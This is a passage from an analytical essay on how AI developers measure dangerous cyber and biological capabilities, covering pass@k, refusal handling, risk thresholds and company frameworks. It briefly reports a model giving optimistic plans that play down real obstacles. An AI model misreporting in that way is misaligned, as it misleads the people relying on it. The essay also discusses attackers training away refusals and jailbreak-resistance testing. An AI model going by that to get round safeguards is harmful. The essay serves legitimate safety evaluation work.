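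But the adjusted score is an upper bound, as OpenAI says, and it becomes less informative as refusals increase. A model that refused every question would score 100%. On the published protocols, the two scores differ by only 4 points, so readers can be fairly sure of Astra's level. On the tacit-knowledge test, they differ by almost 27 points, and the cutoff lies between the two scores.

Evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a helpful-only version. OpenAI did so for some tests tied to the Critical threshold in biology, in areas where it has deliberately trained its models to refuse. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra 0.40. On a test about virus–host interactions, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42. Both versions scored below the cutoffs, which were 0.60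 for the first test and 0.75 for the second, so the choice of version didn't affect either result.

The protein scores also suggest that removing safety training doesn't always raise a model's score. Anthropic's experts mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses they found were somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the final model. It says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment. An evaluator looking for the best result should therefore test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did in its table for the protein test.

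### The case for the usual results

Anthropic says its chemical and biological assessments test whether a model can help a threat actor through long tasks with many steps. It describes these processes as prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. A model that is usually right can still be of little use in such a project.

Suppose a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If nobody checks the work and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

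If the user recognises every failure and can try each step up to three times, a step goes wrong only when all three attempts fail. Each step then succeeds 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³), and the whole project succeeds about 92% of the time. A user who notices only half of the failures, again with up to three tries, gets each step right 88.8% of the time and completes the project about 30% of the time. The model is the same in all three cases, so most of its value depends on whether the user can tell a good answer from a bad one.

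Anthropic's testers saw that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. The errors included figures that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also gave optimistic plans and played down real obstacles, but it readily revised the plans when challenged. So users could often get a better answer, but only if they knew that the previous one was bad.

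Skill also affects what a user can get out of the model. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. The company says that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone even for expert researchers with long experience of such tools. It also says its automated tests are carefully designed to draw out specific abilities as fully as possible. A novice would probably draw out less of the model's ability than those tests do.

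Trying a bad piece of code may waste only a few seconds, but following a bad laboratory plan can waste weeks and materials. An attacker who can tolerate only a few failures will care more about a model's average result than its best one.

These points support Anthropic's practice of comparing a model's mean score with people's scores. On the biological sequence task, Mythos 5.1 could work with tools for two hours, about as long as the human participants had. A mean over eight attempts estimates how well the model would do in a single attempt. Using the best of the eight scores would in effect mean comparing eight sessions by the model with one by a person.

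Anthropic also ran a version of the task closer to what a persistent user would do. It gave the model eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, told it to improve on them and allowed 24 hours of work with tools. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than it had without the reports. The human participants had seen no earlier attempts, so Anthropic did not compare these results with theirs. The cutoffs are based on those participants, so they did not apply to the conditions in which the model did best. Someone who judges a model by its best results would see this as a serious gap.

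A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended the companies' high cutoffs on different grounds, arguing that existing tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, and that this explains much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. If so, under-elicitation would matter less, since even a well-elicited score would be a poor guide to performance on real projects. This is a reason to build longer tests, but it doesn't make a low score better evidence of safety.

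### Measuring the ceiling and the floor

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how far a model's best results can differ from its usual ones. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

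They calculated a ceiling and a floor from those six answers. The ceiling is the chance that at least one of four answers, drawn at random from the six, is right. The floor is the chance that all four are right. If a model got three of the six right, any four answers include at least one right and one wrong, so the ceiling is 100% and the floor is 0%. If it got five right, the ceiling is still 100%, the average is 83% and the floor is 33%.

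The main results apply this to whole families, with four answers for each of four variants. A model reaches the ceiling if at least one of the 16 answers is right, and the floor only if all 16 are. Here are the results for some of the models.

| Model | Single attempt | Family ceiling | Family floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
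| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The strongest and weakest of the 18 models have almost the same ceiling, but their floors are 74 points apart. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single attempt but by more than 29 on the floor, because one wrong answer in 16 is enough to fail a family. A ceiling can therefore be a poor guide to which model someone could rely on, at least when the tasks are easy.

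The floor is a strict standard that people might not meet either. On the starting question of each family, a person working without tools was right 90.8% of the time. If people's mistakes were independent, a person would get four such questions right only about 68% of the time, even with a single attempt at each. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on repeated attempts or on the variants, so nobody knows the human floor. A developer who argues that a model is too unreliable to be dangerous should compare its reliability with that of human assistants.

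None of these percentages apply to danger tests, because the questions are harmless and short, the models had no tools, and the researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. About three quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. But evaluators could calculate the same two figures for a dangerous task from attempts they already run.

Unlike OpenAI, which counts refusals as successes, Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, because a model should not refuse harmless and basic tasks. Opus 5.5 would gain 4.4 points on the family floor if refusals counted as successes. Both choices make sense for their purpose, since a refusal leaves a customer without an answer, but someone who steals a copy of the model may be able to train the refusals away.

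### The facts in dispute

People who hold the two views would agree more often if they knew how easily a model's occasional successes become regular ones. Anthropic's early rule was based on the assumption that this is usually easy, and some of the evidence from *Humanity's First Exam* supports it. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its highest reasoning setting instead of a low one, its family floor rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, while its ceiling was close to 100% at both settings. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the same kind of change raised the floor on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but raised it on visual tasks by only about 3 points. How easily occasional successes become regular can therefore differ a lot between abilities of the same model.

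In tests on dangerous biology, Anthropic's testers found that better prompts and tools partly fixed Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, but gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Anthropic's card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, again describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The passage also reports significant operational problems that came from the products and tools the teams used, not necessarily from the model. Such problems are among the easier ones to fix after release, so the teams' results may understate what later users could do.

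Retrying helps only if a model fails at random, not if it fails in the same way every time. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family floor came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and about half from questions that it got right in only some attempts. Anthropic's reviewers reported that Mythos 5.1 tended to converge on the same design however they prompted it. If that design is bad, more attempts will not help much.

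It is also unclear which users can recognise a good answer. Anthropic ran an exercise in which pairs of biologists and AI specialists worked on a defensive problem in agriculture. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general biologists from that of specialists in the field, although the specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed small technical problems. This suggests a capable model can make up for much of the missing expertise. But all the biologists had a PhD or were at that level, so the result is little evidence about the people with basic training whom the High and CB-1 thresholds describe. CB-2 concerns teams with much more training, who should catch more of a model's errors. Unreliability is therefore weaker evidence of safety there, unless only the scarce experts could spot the mistakes.

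In cyber, a user may need less skill to recognise success, because a program often shows at once whether an attack worked. Attempts also take little time or effort. Best results should therefore count for more in cyber tests than in tests of long laboratory projects, where an error might not be noticed until weeks later.

The two views also differ on whether a developer would notice an improvement in time. If a model is unreliable today, its usual results are a reasonable guide until users learn to make it reliable, provided the developer can find out quickly and add safeguards then. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the failures that now limit these models, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's method will give advance warning. If a model's weights are already public, even an early warning would come too late to add safeguards.

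## Setting the cutoff from expected harm

How much a model's unreliability matters depends partly on how many people would try to misuse it and how much damage one success would do. A test score measures neither, even when compared with an expert's. Some researchers therefore want to estimate how much harm a model would add, decide how much is tolerable, and put the cutoff where the estimate reaches that limit. In effect, they want a figure for the cost of a miss in the cost rule.

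### From tolerable harm to a cutoff

Other dangerous industries already set limits of this kind. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold, because it combines the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI's High describes what a model can do, so it is a capability threshold instead.

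In their procedure, a regulator or company first states how much risk is tolerable, then maps the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the tolerable limit. Developers still test for capabilities, but they can now explain why the threshold is where it is.

A common unit also lets a company compare dangers. Without one, it could tolerate a hundred times more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company that can't change the limit may be tempted to produce a low risk estimate instead.

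Because the estimates are so unreliable, they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company with good reasons to distrust an estimate could keep a capability threshold that looks too lax by that estimate. This caution is sensible, but it also lets a company ignore an estimate it dislikes.

### From a test score to a harm estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, worked out how to do the middle part of this in six steps:

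1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI.
4. Choose tests that bear on them.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given test result would change each number.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values from the experts' ranges many times over.

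The result is a statement such as "a 20% probability of more than $1 billion in damage a year" (the figures here are invented).

The fifth step turns a benchmark score into an estimate of harm. Experts see the benchmark's tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely an attacker, such as a criminal group, would be to complete one stage of an attack with a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. "Can solve" means succeeding more than nine times in ten, so a model gets no credit for a harder task that it solves half the time.

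Murray and colleagues tested whether experts would notice false probabilities. They falsified three of twelve, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, which can be checked against incident reports. No comparable records exist for the effect of a newly trained model. The work also takes experts up to a month of part-time effort for a single scenario.

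Any weakness in the original tests also carries over to the harm estimates. If evaluators failed to draw out a model's full ability, every estimate based on their scores will be too low.

### One score, two verdicts

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this approach to compare the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They call each combination of attacker and attack a pathway. The expected harm on a pathway is

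attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with the model and without any AI, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences over all the pathways. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower if access is restricted to vetted customers. It is higher if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

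In an invented example, a model completes a simulated attack in 4 of 10 runs, and experts judge that a model with this score would raise attackers' chance of success from 1% to 2%. The model would also lead to more attempts.

| | Small attacks | Large attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, without and with the model | 10,000 → 20,000 | 100 → 150 |
| Chance of success | 1% → 2% | 1% → 2% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $200 million |
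| Expected harm per year | $100 million → $400 million | $200 million → $600 million |
| Added harm | $300 million | $400 million |

With public access, the model, which scores 4 out of 10, adds $700 million a year in expected harm. Suppose the multiplier is 2 for open weights and 0.1 for access limited to vetted customers, and society tolerates $1 billion a year. With the same score, the model would exceed the limit if its weights were published, adding $1.4 billion, but would add only $70 million if access were limited to vetted customers.

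The verdict in this example also depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If the chance of success rose only to 1.5%, the model would add $450 million in expected harm with public access and $900 million with open weights, so even open release would be within the limit. A difference of half a percentage point would change the verdict, and no test on a simulated network can measure real success rates that precisely.

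The estimate of how much harm a model adds also depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company could compare its model with a world that already contains its competitors' models. A model that matched a rival's would then add almost no harm, and each company could justify taking risks by pointing to the others. Using a world without AI as the baseline avoids this, but it attributes to each new model some harm that would have happened anyway.

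### The proposed cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues start their cyber estimate from $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. In one, large companies face 50,000 ransomware attacks a year, and half succeed. Each successful attack costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion.

They then assume that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts on this pathway, or 5,000. They take the success rate of these extra attempts from a test in which the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. The added harm is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. This assumes that existing attackers still succeed 50% of the time. If they also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the total added harm on this pathway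 would be $32 billion. Over all ten pathways, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to the model would add $67.9 billion in harm a year.

They also propose a minimum cutoff that every company would share. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would have to fix the tools, the number of runs and a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Success keeps rising with the budget, so a model that fails every run at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. None of the models they list from before April 2026 had completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs that month.

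The rule requires the lower end of a standard confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) to be above zero. This is meant to avoid relying on one lucky run, but a single success is always enough to meet the requirement. With one success in ten runs, for example, the lower end is about 0.25%. The rule therefore amounts to requiring at least one success, which becomes more likely as the number of runs increases. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would trigger the rule with a probability of about 26% in ten runs and 78% in fifty.

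The most developed attempt to base cutoffs on expected harm ended up basing its floor on capability. Anterola and colleagues write that the floor would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it marks the point at which models first completed a whole attack. Their harm estimate is $49.9 billion even for a model that fails all ten runs, since most of the added harm comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes, and the assumed increase in those doesn't depend on the test. With a limit of $1 billion, such a model would already be far too dangerous for public access, so no score on this test could separate tolerable models from intolerable ones.

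The inputs are also mostly assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten pathways' numbers to add up to $500 billion, and they describe the release multipliers as their own uncited starting guesses. The table shows their results for each of the three cybercrime estimates.

| Release | $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
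| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The result for public access holds up well within the model. It stays above $1 billion throughout, and would still be about $18 billion if better defences cancelled all the added harm from the simpler crimes. The result for vetted customers is fragile because, at the central estimate, it would pass $1 billion if the multipliers were too low by a factor of just over three. To get under the limit, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, and Anterola and colleagues say that only independent audits could show whether any company's vetting achieves this.

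The floor is also low by today's standards. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of Critical at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They outline levels above the floor for such models but give no numerical cutoffs.

### When companies' thresholds measure different things

OpenAI's High threshold in cyber depends on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's threshold, in the September 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues examined, requires the model to give enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore reach High at OpenAI while an identical model stayed below Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance because few attackers could get access to it.

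Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what people fear. But it can become circular if the harm estimate takes safeguards into account, since a model could then stay below the threshold for requiring safeguards only because it already has them. A developer can avoid this by estimating the harm the model would cause without safeguards. OpenAI's wording doesn't have this problem, though it can require expensive protection for a model that hardly any attacker could use.

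Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in the version they examined. When GPT-5.5 reached High, OpenAI introduced safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, but no threshold applied to it. A company can restrict a model without a threshold, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2, but outsiders then can't check its decision against a stated trigger. Under the shared floor, both April models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

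### Too little evidence for a biological floor

The same method produced no usable cutoff for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models had not yet mastered, that others had validated, and that covered the whole process from plan to attack. They found none. Uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process, but companies haven't standardised them.

Experts also have almost no data for checking their estimates of biological attacks. Cyber researchers can compare their numbers with breach reports and insurance claims, but the base rate of sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is close to zero. Experts therefore have to estimate how often an imagined attacker would succeed at something nobody is known to have completed.

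The project's chance of success then depends heavily on how the stages fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two stages require hands-on skill and each succeeds 1% of the time. Even if AI guaranteed success at every other stage, the project would succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. But if each of the two stages had three independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the project would succeed about nine times in 10,000. Anterola and colleagues say that experts still disagree about how many stages have such alternatives. They also expect automation to weaken the physical barriers.

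They describe a possible floor for use once someone has collected the missing estimates. It would apply when the 90th percentile of the simulated results showed, for example, a doubling of the chance of success, provided the gain came at the difficult stages. If this means one simulation in ten is enough, the rule treats a miss as about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

For AI that speeds up AI research, they looked for common ground in the companies' thresholds. They didn't try to estimate harm, since nothing like this speedup has happened before. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate, which over a year gives 12 extra months of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months". If "several" means three, that gives 15 months of progress in three months, which is also 12 extra. They propose five times the trend for at least three months as the shared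 threshold. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

The $1 billion limit comes from legislation. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must also come from a single incident, and the damage must be to property.

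These figures are much lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under both laws but less severe than the harm OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. The same gap exists in biology, where the companies wrote their thresholds with mass-casualty attacks in mind.

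The figures also define how bad an event must be, but they don't give a tolerable probability for it. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a limit on expected harm per year, which is a different quantity. A 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $1 billion, and so do 100,000 thefts of $10,000 each, though no single theft would come near the definition in SB 53. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call the figure an order-of-magnitude reference, but the mismatch means that neither law has settled how much risk is acceptable.

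SB 53 doesn't create a shared cutoff either. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Vague frameworks are hard to violate, and all twelve company frameworks graded in the paper scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them.

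### Who decides how much harm is tolerable

Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to settle what limit an AI regulator should set. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged across industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so a regulator could find a precedent for almost any limit in that range.

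Some regulators also reject the idea that only expected harm counts. Dutch nuclear rules allow a one in 100,000 chance a year of an accident that kills ten people, but only a one in a billion chance of an accident that kills 1,000. These limits allow 0.0001 expected deaths a year from the smaller accident and 0.000001 from the larger, so the limit is a hundred times stricter for the larger accident. A limit on total expected harm would treat the two alike if their expected deaths were equal. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates total harm when a few enormous events cause much of it, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

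The consequences of false alarms also affect where the limit should be set. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for a technology with large benefits, or where safeguards are expensive, and a lower one where the harm is irreversible. They think regulators should ideally make this choice, which fits Betz's democratic argument. But a regulator would then have to decide how much scientific advances are worth relative to human lives, and defend that decision in public.

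### Rough numbers with visible assumptions

Even with an agreed limit, the estimates of harm may be too rough to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on good practice. The standard methods come from fields such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the same model can pose very different risks depending on the skills, money and equipment its user already has.

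The cyber estimate illustrates how poorly test scores translate into success rates. Anterola and colleagues used the simulated attack to put the chance of completing the whole attack at 60%. When they instead multiplied together the chances of success at each stage, using expert estimates for a similar crime, they got 8.4%. Using 8.4% would lower the estimate for public access from $67.9 billion to about $52.4 billion. They report the discrepancy as an open question, but the $67.9 billion figure alone doesn't show that one of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of seven.

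Reporting a range may not settle the verdict either. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. They recommend a margin of safety, which means accepting more false alarms.

Supporters reply that capability thresholds depend on the same judgements but in a form that nobody can inspect. Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical forecast can at least be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and no increase appears, forecasters have to revise it, whereas a prediction that an AI model will "significantly" help attackers is very hard to refute. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit risk limit makes any later weakening visible. Without one, outsiders couldn't tell how much more risk Anthropic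 was willing to accept when it reworded its threshold for novel weapons.

This reply is convincing for cyber. Anterola and colleagues published their parameters, so anyone can work out that most of their estimate doesn't depend on the test score, and researchers can replace the guesses with data from victim surveys and insurance claims. In biology, critics can see the assumptions just as clearly, but they have little to replace them with except other guesses.

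## How many attempts, and how many tasks, should count

Anterola and colleagues based their cyber estimate on a success rate of 60%, because the model completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs. That is the rate for a single attempt. If someone can try five times, the same ten runs give a rate of 100%, because only four failed and any five must include a success. Before comparing a score with a cutoff, a developer has to decide how many attempts to allow and how many tasks the model must succeed at.

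### From runs to rates

Suppose evaluators run a model n times at one task and it succeeds c times. To estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, they can look at every possible group of k runs and ask what share of the groups contains a success. There are C(n, k) groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. So

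pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate comes from a 2021 paper by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models trained on code*, and evaluators still use it.

A developer whose model succeeds in one of ten runs could truthfully report a score of 10%, 50% or 100%, depending on the group size k. For k = 1, nine of the ten possible groups are failures, so pass@1 is 10%. For k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is 50%. For k = 10, the only possible group includes the success, so pass@10 is 100%.

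The 100% is the least reliable of these figures. Ten runs can only give a pass@10 estimate of 0% or 100%, but a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Evaluators who want a good estimate of pass@10 should therefore run each task many more than ten times.

Putting the measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates, on average, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For one success in ten runs and k = 5, the formula gives 41%, while counting the share of five-run subsets that include the success gives 50%.

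If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that all k attempts succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k). A model with nine successes in ten runs therefore has an estimated 50% chance of succeeding in all of five attempts. OpenAI applies a similar rule when it tests whether GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to talk it into giving unsafe help. The model passes only if it avoids giving such help in every attack. If it resisted 99% of attacks and these were independent, it would resist all of a hundred attacks only 37% of the time, so the attacker's pass@100 would be 63%.

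Majority voting takes the model's most common answer across several attempts. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Voting can therefore lower a score, while allowing more attempts can never lower pass@k. Voting also works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer, as on a multiple-choice test, and two attempts at a long program or plan will rarely match.

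### Finding the right answer among several

Best-of-n means taking the highest-scoring of n attempts. In a test, the grading program picks that attempt. A user has no such program and has to recognise the best attempt some other way.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber test, SRE-Bench, that gives an idea of how much this matters. The test has 262 program files, and a model has to work out what each one does without seeing its source code. Each file has six objectives and counts as solved only if the model meets all six. In one set of runs, without cyber safeguards or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra had four attempts at each file. It solved 191 files on all four attempts, 33 on three, 23 on two and 13 on only one, and it never solved the remaining two files.

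| Rule | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| At least one of four attempts succeeds | 99.2% |
| Average over single attempts | 88.0% |
| At least three of four attempts succeed | 85.5% |
| All four attempts succeed | 72.9% |

Someone who picked one of the four submissions at random would score 88.0%, and someone who always recognised a correct one would score 99.2%. The difference comes from 69 files for which Astra produced both right and wrong submissions. Spence and colleagues did not test any method of choosing between them and call this an open question.

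Even a fairly good check may not be enough. Suppose a user's check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the user keeps asking until the check accepts something. If the model is right 10% of the time, then out of 100 answers the check accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. The accepted answer is right only half the time, however many attempts the user is willing to make. In general, with p for the model's success rate, a for the share of right answers that the check accepts and b for the share of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

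p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

For a model that is right 1% of the time, the same check gives about 8%. Repeated attempts therefore turn a rare success into a dependable one only if the check accepts wrong answers much less often than the model produces right ones. Running a program to see if it works often comes close to meeting that condition, but judging whether a plan looks sensible usually doesn't.

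### Why four attempts are not four fresh chances

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, solved 55.8% of the SRE-Bench files on a single attempt and 68.7% within four. (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 55.9% for the single attempt.) If all files were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts (1 − 0.442⁴).

The files varied greatly in difficulty. The table compares Sol's results in each area with what four independent attempts would give if every file in that area were equally hard.

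| Area | Files | One attempt | Within four | If independent and equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 64 | 94% | 100% | almost 100% |
| File formats | 64 | 94% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Games | 64 | 13% | 25% | 41% |
| Malware clean-up | 64 | 20% | 48% | 60% |
| Device firmware | 6 | 83% | 83% | almost 100% |

More attempts could barely have raised Sol's score on protocols and file formats. On games, it still failed three quarters of the files after four attempts. Calculating each area separately and combining the results lowers the prediction from 96% to about 76%. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because files within an area also differ in difficulty. For example, Sol solved five of the six firmware files on every attempt and never solved the other.

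METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the same pattern for GPT-5, a model from 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was roughly 50%. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, GPT-5 would complete about 94% of the tasks within four attempts. But if it can't do the tasks it always failed, it could never complete more than about 67%, however many attempts it had.

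A failed attempt is evidence that the task is too hard for the model. When Sol failed an attempt, it succeeded in at least one of the other three only 29% of the time. If the attempts had been independent and the files equally hard, that figure would have been 91%.

Assuming that attempts are independent causes the opposite error, an underestimate, when every attempt has to succeed. Astra succeeded on 88.0% of attempts, so if they were independent, all four would succeed on about 60% of the files. The actual figure was 73%. Evaluators can avoid both errors by calculating pass@k for each task and then averaging over the tasks.

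Testers can't extend their results far beyond the number of runs they made. If Sol failed a file four times, its success rate on that file could be zero or 20%, because a model with a 20% rate fails four times in a row 41% of the time. An attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly solve the file if the rate were 20%, but never if it were zero.

### Long attempts and short ones

The number of attempts means little without the size of each attempt. Spence and colleagues ran Sol at four levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much text the model writes while working. They measured that text in tokens.

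| Effort | Tokens per attempt | One attempt | Within four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 28,900 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| High | 70,900 | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Extra high | 143,300 | 41.2% | 53.8% |
| Maximum | 241,500 | 55.8% | 68.7% |

With four attempts at medium effort, Sol used about 116,000 tokens and solved 8.8% of the files. With one attempt at extra high effort, it used about a quarter more tokens and solved 41.2%. A developer that allowed many short attempts could therefore look thorough and still greatly underestimate the model. The choice of model also affected the results more than the number of attempts did. Astra solved 72.2% in one attempt at medium effort, more than Sol solved in four attempts at maximum effort.

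It isn't always clear what counts as one attempt, either. When OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a well-protected web browser, Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are other agents that do parts of the work. After 29 hours it had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official version. This counts as a single run, but an evaluator who gave 64 separate agents one try each might count 64 attempts.

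### How the choice changes published results

In 2025 AI companies allowed very different numbers of attempts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares their safety practices, listed 30 attempts for Anthropic's cyber exercises and 12 for OpenAI's. OpenAI often allowed only one attempt in its tests of AI self-improvement, but used majority voting over 32 attempts for multiple-choice questions on biological risk.

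Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts. Its score, meaning its chance of succeeding at least once, would be 5% with one attempt, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30. With a cutoff of 50%, only the 30-attempt score would count as a sign of danger. Comparing two companies' cyber scores makes little sense unless they allowed the same number of attempts or published enough runs to recalculate the scores.

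Rescoring Google DeepMind's AI research test raised the model's score from about 0.15 to about 0.72, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Any cutoff between those two figures would have given opposite results for the same model. If the score were a plain success rate and the attempts were independent, going from 0.15 to 0.72 would take about eight attempts. That is a small number for a researcher who can run attempts overnight and keep the best.

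OpenAI published both kinds of figure for GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack exercises run by the security company Irregular. Astra solved 9 of the 10 at least once and had an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 at least once and averaged 27%. Astra's score is therefore 1.5 times Sol's by the count, but more than twice Sol's by the average. If the cutoff had been a hypothetical 80%, Astra would have been above it by the count (90%) and well below it by the average.

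OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts Irregular allowed, so "at least once" could mean once in three or once in thirty. The average success rate is easier to interpret because more attempts don't by themselves raise it. The two figures are most useful together. Astra averaged about 66% on the nine exercises it could solve, so its successes there weren't rare accidents.

ExploitBench, another test in Astra's system card, can produce higher scores than best-of-n because it pools partial results across attempts. For each of 41 known software flaws, evaluators check for 16 signs of progress towards full control of a program, and the model gets credit for each sign that appears in any of five attempts. If one attempt showed four signs and another showed four different ones, the model would score 8 out of 16, twice what either attempt earned alone. One attempt that gains full control earns all 16.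 Pooling makes sense if an attacker could combine the partial results, but it overstates what the model can do if the steps only work together within one attempt. This hardly matters for Astra, because it scored 100%, though OpenAI suspects that the model's knowledge of old flaws inflated this result.

### How reliable is reliable enough

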